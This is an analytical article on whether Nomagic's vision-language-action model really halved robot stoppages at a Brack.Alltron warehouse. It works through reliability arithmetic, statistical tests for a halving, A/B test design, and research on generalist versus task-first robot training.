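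Remote operators may also have been watching during these shifts. Nomagic advertised such operators on a product page from 2022. If they were still on duty, "autonomous" meant only that nobody was in the warehouse.

### Not at 99.9% alone

Nomagic admits that its VLAs do not yet reach 99.9% success on their own. That is easier to believe than its claim that interventions halved, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortfall. It did soften the admission by telling Kahn that no other company's VLAs in customers' hands had reached that rate either.

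The admission, taken literally, would be true of a model that succeeds 99.8% of the time and of one that succeeds half the time. Wulfmeier is a little more specific, writing that today's models, including those companies develop in-house, are "well below the success rates production demands" when they work alone. So the shortfall is more than a few tenths of a percentage point, but Nomagic has not published a success rate for the VLA, either across all the cases it receives or for any one kind.

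The admission is consistent with the halving, since the harness exists to handle the model's failures. But it means any credit for the halving belongs to the combined system, which is how Wulfmeier presents it.

It is less clear what the 99.9% measures. Nowicki told Fortune that it "isn't a marketing number", but Nomagic has used it for several different things. In March 2024 Nomagic advertised a customer satisfaction rate of 99.9%, and in the same release Cygan promised 99.9% accuracy. Five months later, d'Orgeval said that a robot should be able to pick 95% of products, and that it had to work more than 99.9% of the time on those. Wulfmeier uses the figure for autonomous operation. A robot could put the right item in 99.9% of its cartons and still need help far more often than once in a thousand picks, as long as someone corrected each problem before the carton left. The number is best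 read as the company's general reliability target, and it can't substitute for the missing intervention rate.

By early December 2026, neither Nomagic nor Brack.Alltron appeared to have published a newer intervention figure or any of the missing details. In his essay, Wulfmeier promised a detailed post soon on the visual understanding of particular tasks, not on the VLA's record. *The Last Few Percent*, which he wrote with Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, seems to be that post. It compares the false-alarm rate of Nomagic's item-counting system with that of general models. Nomagic has yet to publish a comparison of this kind for the VLA.

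## The arithmetic of robot stoppages

How much halving the rate of stoppages changes a night shift depends on how high the rate was before. Nomagic has not published that rate, so the numbers used here are invented unless credited to a source. The calculations show how the quantities depend on each other and are not estimates for Brack.Alltron. The examples assume 200 picks an hour, the maximum that inVISION gave for the retailer in 2023.

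### From success rate to quiet shifts

In these examples, a pick succeeds if it ends without a person's help, even if the robot needs several attempts. Suppose that a share $p$ of picks fails in this sense and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that the robot makes $n$ picks in a row without a stop is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

This chance falls quickly as $n$ grows. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a simulator for testing factory robots over long runs, gives the example of a robot that succeeds at 95% of its jobs. That robot would complete 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a robot that succeeds at 99%.

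A ten-hour shift at 200 picks an hour has 2,000 picks. The last column of the table is for a shift when nobody can help, on site or remotely, so the robot stands idle after its first stop. If it stops $\lambda$ times an hour on average, it works for an average of $(1-e^{-10\lambda})/\lambda$ hours out of ten.

| Success rate | Stops per hour | Chance of ten hours with no stop | Average time worked if nobody can help |
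|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | Practically zero | 1.5 minutes |
| 99% | 2 | Practically zero | 30 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 14% | 4.3 hours |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 37% | 6.3 hours |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 90% | 9.5 hours |

Halving the robot's stops raises the share of picks it completes without one from 99.9% to 99.95%. The chance of a shift with no stops rises from 14% to 37%, so almost two shifts in three still have at least one. For a 90% chance of no stops, the robot could stop only about once in 19,000 picks, compared with once in 1,000 at 99.9%. Reaching that rate would take more than four successive halvings.

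Halving the stops adds two hours of unattended work between 99.9% and 99.95%, but much less at either end of the table. Going from two stops an hour to one adds only half an hour, because the robot still gets stuck early in the shift. At one stop in 19,000 picks, the robot already works unattended for about nine and a half hours of the ten-hour shift, so a halving adds about 15 minutes.

Nowicki told Kahn that 99.9% reliability is "the cost of being allowed in the building". If he meant that 99.9% of picks need no help, a robot that only just met this standard would get stuck in about six out of seven unattended ten-hour shifts.

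### How many robots one person can help

When people are available, the cost of a stop depends mainly on how long they need to fix it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IE}{IE}$$

The neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot works before it needs attention. The interaction effort, $IE$, is roughly how long a person spends on the robot at each stop. If a robot works for 60 minutes between stops and each stop takes 5 minutes to fix, one person can serve at most (60 + 5)/5 = 13 robots.

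Plus One Robotics, an American company whose remote staff help parcel-picking robots, has published how long this help takes. According to Suay, Majumdar and Grollman in *Robots Work, People Rule*, a remote worker clicks on the item to pick in the robot's camera image, and the robot is running again within five to six seconds. If someone has to walk to the robot, recovery can take minutes or longer. Steering a robot arm remotely, as Nomagic's operators sometimes do, presumably takes somewhere in between.

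| Helper's time per stop | Robots per helper at 40 stops an hour (80% success) | At one stop an hour | At one stop every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 16 | 601 | 1,201 |
| 1 minute | 2.5 | 61 | 121 |
| 5 minutes | 1.3 | 13 | 25 |

The rates in this table are per hour of running time. In theory, halving them almost doubles the number of robots one person can serve.

Wulfmeier said in Fortune that 80% is basically useless in a real warehouse, but that is true only if stops are slow to fix or nobody is there to fix them. If each stop lasts five minutes, the robot works for a minute and a half between stops and manages about 46 picks an hour, while its helper has time for hardly anything else. If each stop lasts six seconds, the robot runs 94% of the time, and one person can serve up to 16 robots. Suay and colleagues describe a real system that needed even more help. Over 15 weeks,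 about 23,000 of its 36,000 pick cycles triggered a request to a person. They concluded that the system sustained its throughput, though they gave no hourly figure.

He also said that the economics often collapse if a robot needs a person even once an hour. At 200 picks an hour, that means 99.5% success. A large site could tolerate that, since one worker could look after a dozen robots. A site with two robots would need that worker for only ten minutes an hour but would still have to keep someone within reach for the whole shift. On an unattended Sunday, a robot would stop after about an hour and stay stopped until someone arrived. The remark therefore applies best to small sites and unattended shifts, and Brack.Alltron runs autonomous shifts on Sundays.

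The fan-out figures are upper limits because they assume that the helper is never idle and that no two robots stop at once. Olsen and Goodrich add that the effort per robot grows with the number of robots, since the helper has to remember what each one was doing. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots as they practise tasks such as handling a test tube would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These averages don't limit how many robots could need help at once or how long they could wait.

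Halving the stops also shortens the wait for help. Suppose six robots each stop once an hour and share one helper, who takes five minutes on average to fix each stop. If stops and repair times vary at random, a robot that gets stuck will find the helper busy about 37% of the time. With half as many stops, this falls to about 20%.

A robot can also go longer between stops just by working more slowly, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a VLA from Tommoro Robotics, therefore reports both tasks completed per hour and mean time between interventions, which is the running time divided by the number of interventions. In simulation, the new model went 39.2 seconds between interventions, against 30.5 for π0.5, which is only 22% fewer interventions an hour. But it also completed almost five times as many tasks an hour, so it needed about 84% fewer interventions per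 completed task. The reduction per hour and the reduction per pick can differ this much whenever a new model changes the robot's speed.

### How an imperfect model can halve the stops

The VLA at Brack.Alltron handles only some kinds of edge case, and Nomagic concedes that it falls short of 99.9% on its own. Neither fact rules out a halving. Let $S$ be the number of stops before the VLA, $c$ the share of them that belong to the targeted kinds, and $r$ the share of those that the VLA resolves. The VLA receives $cS$ cases and prevents $rcS$ stops, so the number left is

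$$S_{\text{new}} = S - rcS = S(1 - cr)$$

Stops fall by the fraction $c \times r$, where $c$ is the share of all stops that are of the kinds the VLA targets and $r$ is the share of those it resolves. If $c$ is 60% and $r$ is 83%, stops fall by 0.6 × 0.83, or almost exactly half, even though the VLA fails in about one in six of the cases it targets. A robot that succeeded at 99.9% of its picks would now succeed at 99.95%.

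Making the VLA more reliable would help only a little. If it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the kinds of stops it already targets, it would cut total stops by 60% instead of 50%. The other 40% of stops are of kinds it doesn't target, so the engineers would gain more by extending it to those.

Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the VLA can halve the total only if $c$, the share of all stops that the targeted kinds caused, is at least half. If $c$ is exactly half, the VLA would have to resolve every targeted case.

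The claim could refer to all robot-caused interventions or only to the targeted kinds. If all of them halved, $c \times r$ is about 0.5. If only the targeted kinds halved, $r$ is 0.5 and the total fell by half of $c$. With $c$ at 0.6, the total would fall by 30%, and a robot that started at 99.9% would have a 25% chance of a quiet ten-hour shift, compared with 37% if all interventions had halved. With $c$ at 0.2, the total would fall by only 10%, and the chance would be about 17%, slightly above the original 14%.

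The formula assumes that the VLA receives only cases that would otherwise have stopped the robot. Suppose that, for every stop the robot used to have, the VLA also receives one case that the classical stack would have solved, and fails in 17% of these extra cases. Stops then fall by 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33, a third instead of a half.

### Why the next halving is harder

The table shows an invented long tail of edge cases, for a fleet that has 1,000 stops in every million picks.

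| Group | Number of kinds | Stops per kind in a million picks | Stops in a million picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Uncommon | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Rare | 1,600 | 0.1 | 160 |

A VLA that resolves 83% of the cases in the common group removes about 500 stops, which is the first halving. It needs training on only six kinds of stop, and the robots record each kind 100 times per million picks.

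The second halving has to remove another 250 stops. Making the VLA perfect on the six common kinds would remove only the 100 or so left in that group, so engineers would also have to teach it about 45 of the uncommon kinds, again with 83% success. The third halving has to remove 125 stops, but the uncommon group has only about 90 left. Engineers would have to solve all of those and more than 400 of the rare kinds, each of which turns up once in ten million picks. Even at two million picks a month, the volume Nomagic reports for Zalando, the robots would meet a given rare kind about once in five months.

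In a talk on self-driving car safety, Koopman (2018) gave a more extreme example. Two cars each have a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and each drives a billion test miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, so it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds and meets only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The two cars looked equally safe before the fixes, so one could not tell from a robot's starting rate of stops how much further it can improve.

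Some people expect progress to slow less than this. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, called progress in self-driving a march of nines, in which each added nine takes the same amount of work. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine and cuts failures to a tenth, which is about three and a third halvings. By that rule, the third halving would take no more work than the first, though it would save fewer stops, 125 instead of 500 in the example.

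The difficulty of later halvings depends largely on whether a model can resolve kinds of failure it has never seen. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) describes how a heavy tail of rare situations could defeat the simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing, and suggests generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations. A VLA that learned to push down a protruding box might also manage a protruding bottle, in which case one fix would cover many kinds of rare failure. Routines that engineers write for one kind of failure cannot generalise this way, which is the best reason to expect more from a VLA than from further repairs to the classical stack. Nomagic has not reported whether its model resolves any kinds of failure it was not trained on.

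New items also keep adding to the long tail of rare cases. Erik Nieves, the chief executive of Plus One Robotics, argues in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* that a system trained on every product in a building would work for about two days, until a new package or an old product in promotional wrapping arrived. A robot may therefore need some new training just to keep its rate of stops from rising.

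### How many stops it takes to show a halving

Stops vary by chance, so one period can have half as many as another even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, statisticians usually treat the stops as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate, and calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates. SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the formula. With $d_1$ stops in $T_1$ hours before the change and $d_2$ stops in $T_2$ hours after it, the 95% interval for the ratio runs between the two values of

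$$\frac{d_2/T_2}{d_1/T_1}\;\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_1}+\frac{1}{d_2}}\right)$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the rate halved, and a ratio of 1 means it did not change. The rate can be measured per pick just as well as per hour. Cochrane, which publishes guidance for reviews of medical trials, recommends the same kind of ratio for events that can happen to a patient more than once, such as heart attacks.

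The table assumes equal periods and a starting rate of 0.2 stops an hour, as at 99.9% success.

| Stops before and after | Robot-hours in each period | 95% interval for the ratio | Change in stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 50 | 0.17 to 1.46 | Between an 83% fall and a 46% rise |
| 40 and 20 | 200 | 0.29 to 0.86 | A fall of 14% to 71% |
| 400 and 200 | 2,000 | 0.42 to 0.59 | A fall of 41% to 58% |

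A drop from ten stops to five is almost no evidence of a real change. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) describes an exact method for this comparison. If the underlying rate has not changed and the periods are equally long, each of the 15 stops is equally likely to fall in either period. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 then happens about 30% of the time. The exact interval, about 0.13 to 1.61, is also wider than the approximate one in the table.

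If the counts are 40 and 20, the fall is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from a seventh to more than two thirds. Only the largest sample is big enough to show with much precision that interventions "roughly halved".

The eight weeks or so between the announcement of the deployment and the Fortune article could have been long enough to detect a halving. One robot working ten hours a day would run for 560 hours in that time. At 0.2 stops an hour, it would have stopped about 112 times under the old software, and a fall to 56 would give an interval of 0.36 to 0.69 for the ratio of the new stop rate to the old. But if the robot already stopped only once in 19,000 picks, it would have stopped about six times under the old software, and a halving would be impossible to distinguish from luck. The less often the robots stopped before the VLA, the more robots or weeks Nomagic would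 have needed.

All these intervals are too narrow if stops come in clusters. One badly packed delivery can stop a robot several times in a morning, and a product left sticking out can block the next pick. If every incident caused four stops, 40 stops against 20 would be 10 incidents against 5, and the interval would widen to 0.17 to 1.46. *HolidayFactory 1.0* similarly argues that when robots work without a reset between jobs, evaluators have to treat whole runs as the unit or otherwise account for the dependence, because each job depends on the state that earlier ones left behind.

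### What else could halve the rate

A larger sample does not help if something other than the VLA changed between the two periods. Suppose that soft bags stop the robot 3 times per 1,000 picks and boxes stop it 0.2 times. If bags make up 30% of picks in winter and 12% in early summer, and boxes make up the rest, the overall rate falls from 1.04 to 0.54 per 1,000 picks, almost a halving, with no change in the software. Comparing bags with bags and boxes with boxes would show that neither rate had changed. The SAS manual recommends calculating separate rates whenever groups differ.

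The effects of upgrades made at the same time multiply. If improvements to the classical stack cut stops by 30% and the VLA cuts the remaining ones by 29%, about half the original stops remain (0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). Both upgrades would have helped, but the VLA would have eliminated less than a third of the original stops.

A company can also cut stops by excluding hard products from robot picking. This lowers coverage, the share of SKUs that the robots may attempt, and moves the work to people who pick by hand. Suppose a warehouse sends 9,500 of every 10,000 items to its robots, which stop 10 times. If the 100 hardest items cause half of the stops, excluding them halves the intervention rate and, at five minutes per stop, saves 25 minutes of human help. But if a person needs 20 seconds to pick each excluded item, manual picking increases by 33 minutes, so people work about 8 minutes more overall.

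Nomagic's reported coverage of more than 95% would still be accurate if coverage had fallen from 99% to 96%. Some human work also appears in neither the coverage figure nor the intervention figure. For example, Plus One's system for parcel carriers sends accidental double picks to a reject bin, where an employee sorts them while the robot keeps working. To account for all the human work, Nomagic would have to publish the number of stops, refused items and rejected picks per 1,000 items ordered, along with the minutes people spent on each.

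### A fair A/B test

Running both versions of the software at the same time deals with most of these problems. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of ranking candidate grasps on Amazon's package-sorting robots, with about 1.16 million picks for each, spread across the working fleet. When the robots gripped packages near the centre, the best learned ranking failed in 6.3% of picks, against 7.7% for the better of two rankings based on hand-written rules, a fall of 19%. When the robots could grip anywhere on a package, failures fell from 9.4% to 6.9%, a fall of 27%. Most of these failed picks presumably needed no person to intervene, but the two results still show how much an improvement depends on the system it replaces. A halving at Brack.Alltron could therefore partly reflect weaknesses in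 the old routines.

Randomly assigning each targeted case to the VLA or the old routine could attribute some stops to the wrong system. If the VLA leaves a bin in disorder, it can cause a stop several picks later, when the old routine may be in control, and the stop would be counted against that routine. Randomizing whole shifts would be safer. Before each shift, the software would randomly enable or disable the VLA on each robot. The classical stack and the list of permitted products would stay the same in both groups. Analysts would compare shifts instead of single stops, which would also account for stops that cluster within a shift.

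The engineers would have to write down beforehand what counts as an intervention, including remote help. Ideally, the remote operators would not know which version is running, because they often decide for themselves when to step in. *RoboArena* (2025) uses double-blind comparisons to rank robot models in different laboratories. Blinding would be only partly possible in a warehouse, because an operator might recognise the VLA by its slow movements.

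At 0.2 stops an hour, a test with about 400 stops in one group and 200 in the other would take 400 ten-hour shifts, or 20 days for 20 robots. If the engineers checked the results every evening and ended the test as soon as they saw a halving, they would mistake a lucky week for a success. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents sequential tests that allow early stopping without this error and can use finer measures than success or failure. For a picking robot, such a measure could be the minutes of human help per 1,000 items, which would count a walk across the warehouse as more than a six-second click.

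## The lab's case for mastering one task first, and the experiments that bear on it

Even a well-run A/B test would show only whether the VLA reduced stoppages at Brack.Alltron. Wulfmeier's essay makes the broader claim that robots will become reliable by mastering one job in paid use and then spreading to neighbouring jobs. Most of his field is instead pursuing a generality-first strategy, training one large model on many tasks and refining it later. The halving at Brack.Alltron doesn't show which strategy is better, because Nomagic starts from general models and then adapts them. Experiments at other labs are more useful, since some of them change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

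### Wulfmeier's argument

Wulfmeier argues that a robot can't work alone until it can handle the long tail of rare situations. Nobody can list these in advance, so they show up only when robots do real work. He concludes that getting from a good demonstration to 99.9% reliability or more requires deployment, and that pretraining, the initial training on a large general collection of data, won't be enough.

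Rare situations clearly limit autonomy, because a robot that has solved all the common ones still stops for the rest. The claim that they appear only in real use is right about discovering them, but robots can also practise them in a lab. An engineer might never think of a shoebox whose lid has slid under the next box, but once a warehouse robot has encountered that situation, a lab can set it up a hundred times in an afternoon.

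These premises don't fully support the conclusion. Even if rare situations appear only in deployment, a general model might handle most of them at first sight, as a new warehouse worker does. Wulfmeier doubts this because he thinks training helps most when it is close to the job, as mathematical texts help a language model with quantitative problems. On this view, a picking robot learns more from an hour of data on plastic bags in storage bins than from an hour of kitchen videos.

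Wulfmeier also argues from cost. He told Kahn that simulation and teleoperation (a person steering the robot to record examples) can bring a model to about 80% on a fairly wide range of tasks, but he doubts that either can close the remaining gap at an acceptable cost. A company has to pay for every hour of teleoperation, whereas warehouse robots produce recordings while doing work that customers already pay for. He compares these recordings to the internet, which is also a by-product of people doing other things, and says robot operators currently discard most of them. He doesn't reject simulation, which he worked on extensively at DeepMind and which Nomagic uses in parts of its training.

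The classical stack makes this strategy possible, since customers won't let a robot into the building until it is useful. That is why Wulfmeier thinks a startup can't use the same strategy. The argument favors a company that already has a fleet, but it could still be right.

### What the robots record

This plan centres on the Library of Chaos, which Nomagic describes as millions of interactions with products, recorded in live warehouses and turned into labelled examples. The company says that every new robot meets new edge cases and that training on them improves the whole fleet, a process it calls a flywheel.

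The collection probably also contains many ordinary picks. A caption in Wulfmeier's essay gives its size as millions of edge cases, but Nowicki has said that edge cases make up less than 1% of the robots' operations. A fleet making five million picks a month would encounter fewer than 50,000 edge cases a month and need more than three years to collect two million. The Library's own page uses the more cautious term "SKU interactions".

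Ordinary picks are still useful for learning what products look like and how they move. Nomagic reports two million picks a month for Zalando, or about 5,600 hours of recordings if each pick takes ten seconds.

A bigger limitation is that most of these recordings presumably show the classical stack at work. A model that copies them can learn to pick as the classical stack does, but it can't learn to push down a protruding box if the stack never does so. Wulfmeier proposes patching the model with a few successful demonstrations, imperfect attempts by the classical stack and targeted simulation, and then letting it practise. Remote operators, whom his essay doesn't mention, could be another good source, because a recording of one steering a stuck arm free contains both the problem and a solution.

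### Conventional engineering as a source of data

The robotics professor Ken Goldberg reached a similar position a year earlier. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time contained about one year of data.

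Goldberg sees problems with each of the usual ways to get more training data. Teleoperation is slow. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet extract precise hand movements from it.

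He proposes instead to make robots good enough to sell by using conventional engineering, with separate modules that engineers can test and replace one at a time. Those robots then collect data while they work. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package and need a person's help a few times an hour, but in four years they sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data.

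The comparison with 100,000 years is less alarming than it looks because it assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that data collection won't speed up, though it already has. The 50,000 hours of robot recordings that Wu and colleagues used in 2026 come to almost six years. The comparison also weakens the case for Goldberg's own remedy, since Ambi's 22 years would fill about 0.02% of the gap. His argument is stronger if an hour of recordings from a robot's own job is worth far more than an hour of general data, as Wulfmeier believes.

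Goldberg accepts that large models trained end to end, without separate modules, will eventually surpass engineering and produce general-purpose robots. He disagrees with the companies building such models about how long this will take and what to do in the meantime. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which other leading roboticists summarise a heated debate over the same question.

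### The case for general models

Supporters of building general robot models first can point to language, where general models overtook systems built for single tasks. Physical Intelligence, the American lab behind π0.5, also argues that few companies can develop robot intelligence themselves and that there is no widely known recipe for it. It therefore wants to provide a shared layer that anyone can build on, much as software companies now build on language models.

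The best technical argument for training a model on many tasks is that rare situations consist largely of common parts. A bottle jammed under a cardboard flap may turn up once in ten million picks, but bottles, flaps and jammed objects are all common. A model that can recombine what it has learned wouldn't need a recording of every combination. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports early signs of this ability. The model used kitchen appliances that were new to it, and it folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings. It also performed as well as models that the lab had fine-tuned for single tasks, so breadth didn't reduce its skill in those tests.

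Breadth might also reduce how much data each new job needs. Generalist, a Californian company, reports that with about an hour of robot data per task, its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. That is far above Wulfmeier's 80%, but a robot making 200 picks an hour would still fail twice an hour at that rate, and the company concedes that GEN-1 can't solve every task.

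A lab that builds general-purpose models doesn't need its own robot fleet to learn from deployment, either. Physical Intelligence works with companies that deploy robots, and in October 2026 it opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their robots. A rival of Nomagic with a few hundred hours of warehouse recordings could start from one of those models.

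Despite their slogans, the two camps mainly disagree about what to do first and where the hardest part of the work lies. Wulfmeier calls generalist models capable, and Nomagic builds on them. In its April release on his appointment, Nomagic described its goal as a "Robotics Foundation Model" that generalises across complex physical tasks.

### How far a little task data goes

Engineers at Siemens tested how much work it takes to get a general model ready for one factory job. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot at a plant in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags and fit it into the space beside the product in a cardboard box. Nothing could stick out above the product, because the box had to close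 flat.

The engineers started from π0.5 and worked out a method over around 900 recorded attempts in a laboratory. They gave up on shaking the bag to settle its contents, as a person would, partly because the model has no memory and handles repeated movements poorly. They then had about two weeks in the factory, where operators steered the robot through the task in three rounds of 693, 199 and 1,401 recordings, beginning with small, tidy piles and ending with realistic ones. The model had to reach 70% success before the next round could start. Between rounds, the engineers reviewed the failures and recorded 242 recoveries from problems such as a failed grasp or two bags lifted together. The factory recordings came to 2,535, or about ten hours.

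Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations", but they don't give an overall figure. In the two trials with realistic piles, each with 30 bags, part of the contents stayed on top of the product in 65% of the failed attempts, and the robot took several bags at once in 23%. These percentages are consistent with 13 failures in each trial, or about 57% success, but other counts would fit too.

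The result supports Wulfmeier's view that a general model with a modest amount of task data falls well short of what production requires, but it is weaker evidence that deployment would close the gap. The robot did no paid work, and ten hours of data is tiny next to what Nomagic's fleet records. Many failures also happened because the cameras had a poor view of the bag, which more recordings of the same view might not fix.

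Lin and colleagues had more success with a similar amount of data, though not in a factory. They collected 200 demonstrations, or roughly five hours, for each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag and putting away clean dishes. They then compared three models. One trained only on those demonstrations, another first trained on 523 hours of recordings from the same type of robot, and the third also trained on images with text, descriptions of human videos and recordings from other robots. The third model completed 90.2% of the steps on average, a score that includes partly finished tasks and so isn't the share of tasks it completed. Lin and colleagues put the improvement at 22.8% over the model with robot data alone and 42.9% over the model with no earlier training. Those two models often failed at precise movements, such as getting a cap onto a bottle.

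In their simulated tests, the broad data that helped with new tasks and changed surroundings made no statistically significant difference on tasks the model had already trained on. Training on movements that software infers from videos helped when there was little robot data but stopped helping as the robot data grew. A company with millions of recordings of one task might therefore gain little from broad data on its routine picks. But new packages keep arriving in a warehouse, and lighting and backgrounds differ between sites. These conditions are closer to those in which broad data helped, so the study supports Nomagic's practice of starting from a general model as much as its emphasis on one task.

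### Learning from corrections

For the recoveries at Siemens, operators steered the robot into a bad position and then recorded the way out. Those positions may have differed from the ones the model gets into on its own. Zhu and colleagues recommend instead letting the model run and taking over when it fails.

This addresses a general problem with imitation, the usual way to train a VLA. The model learns to reproduce what a person did in each recorded situation, and most recordings show the task going well. If the gripper ends up a centimetre off, the model is in a situation that the recordings barely cover. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it even further from the recorded situations.

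Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, use a method called data aggregation, or DAgger, to train a laundry-folding robot. The current model controls the robot while an operator watches. When the model gets into trouble, the operator takes over completely, brings the cloth back into a workable state and hands control back. The movement at moment $t$ is

$$a_t = g_t\,a_t^{H} + (1-g_t)\,a_t^{\theta}$$

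where $a_t^{H}$ is the operator's movement, $a_t^{\theta}$ is the model's, and $g_t$ is 1 while the operator has control and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, the engineers add only the operator's movements to the training data $\mathcal{D}$, together with what the robot observed at the time, $o_t$:

$$\mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \{(o_t, a_t^{H}) : g_t = 1\}$$

They retrain the model on the larger collection and repeat, so each round of new data comes from situations where the current model fails. Su and colleagues add that the operator intervenes less as the model improves, so the intervention rate indicates whether more corrections are worth collecting.

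They tested the finished model, DeMaVLA, on shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, with 20 trials for each. The robot had five minutes to take a crumpled item from a basket and fold it. DeMaVLA succeeded in 92.5% of trials, against 76.3% for π0, an older general model they had fine-tuned for folding. Most of the difference came from towels, where DeMaVLA folded all 20 and π0 folded 11. The two models also differed in design and pretraining, and no test removed only the corrections, so nobody can tell how much the corrections contributed.

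The only experiment that isolated a cause supports broad pretraining. Su and colleagues pretrained three versions of their model on 500, 2,500 and 5,000 hours of varied two-armed work, then trained all three on the same shirt-folding data. The three versions succeeded in 55%, 70% and 100% of trials, respectively. Nomagic's robots at Zalando probably record about 5,000 hours a month, but nearly all of it shows one kind of work, whereas Su and colleagues' pretraining data ranged from household tidying to industrial handling. Their data also included other folding tasks, so some of the benefit may have come from tasks similar to shirt folding.

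The same paper provides some support for mastering one task first. The engineers collected folding data one garment at a time and needed less for each new one: 21.9 hours for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. Su and colleagues attribute this to skills that carried over from the earlier garments, which is how Wulfmeier expects a robot to expand from one mastered task to the next. But they didn't try another order, and towels might have needed only three hours even if they had come first.

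### Learning from experience

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6* that human corrections have limits: taking over from the robot disrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and it does little to make the robot faster. Their model, from Physical Intelligence, also learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

The reward is a simple score. Every time step costs one point, a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty, and success costs nothing more. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images. On a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps still to go. The training program can then calculate whether a short series of $N$ steps left the robot better off than expected. This quantity is called the advantage:

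$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the score for one step. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, then predicts 70 after the robot has worked for 10 steps. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so the movement saved 20 steps. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 150, the advantage would be −60.

The program labels a movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and negative otherwise. Corrective movements made by people are always labeled positive. The VLA trains on all the movements, with the label as part of its input, and engineers can then prompt it for positive movements only. This lets it use data from bad attempts without copying them.

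Amin and colleagues compared the model after practice with the same model before it, when it had only demonstrations of the task to learn from. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates ended above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. In the cardboard box task, each round of practice used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

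Another of their tests is closer to what Nomagic says it did, because it targeted a single kind of failure. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier model often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

A warehouse could take a long time to produce that many attempts. In the invented fleet from the earlier example of successive halvings, a common kind of edge case occurred 100 times in a million picks. At two million picks a month, collecting 1,200 attempts would take six months. For a rare kind that occurred once in ten million picks, it would take 500 years. For the model to handle the rare kinds, Nomagic would have to stage them in a laboratory, simulate them or rely on the model to generalise.

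The method also suits a warehouse because it collects attempts in batches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this lets engineers check each new version of the model on the robot before the next round. Many forms of reinforcement learning instead update the model continuously, and according to the survey, these methods often need many attempts and can be unstable with large VLAs.

These results are the best experimental support for Wulfmeier's claim about the final gains in reliability, although they come from a lab that puts generality first. The model began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and practice on the particular task then removed about half of the remaining failures. But people set up and judged most of that practice, and a 97% success rate on one T-shirt is still far from 99.9% across a warehouse's whole range of items.

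### Improving the system around the model

A robot can also fail less often without any change to its VLA. In *Harness VLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a planning agent to control the model. The agent is a language-model program of the kind used to write software, such as Claude Code or Codex. It uses camera images to choose from a short list of commands that move the arm to a point, turn the wrist or open the gripper, for example. It calls the VLA only for tasks that involve contact, such as grasping an object or turning a tap. If a grasp fails, the agent moves the arm to a better starting position and runs the VLA again.

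On 800 simulated tabletop trials with changed instructions or swapped object positions, the VLA alone succeeded 50.0% of the time. Adding the agent raised this to 82.4%, cutting failures by almost two thirds. The paper's headline gain of 38.6 points is larger because it compares the system with a rival, not with the same VLA alone. On the ordinary versions of these tasks, the agent made almost no difference (96.0% against 95.3%). It helped when the situation differed from the VLA's training, as Nomagic's edge cases do.

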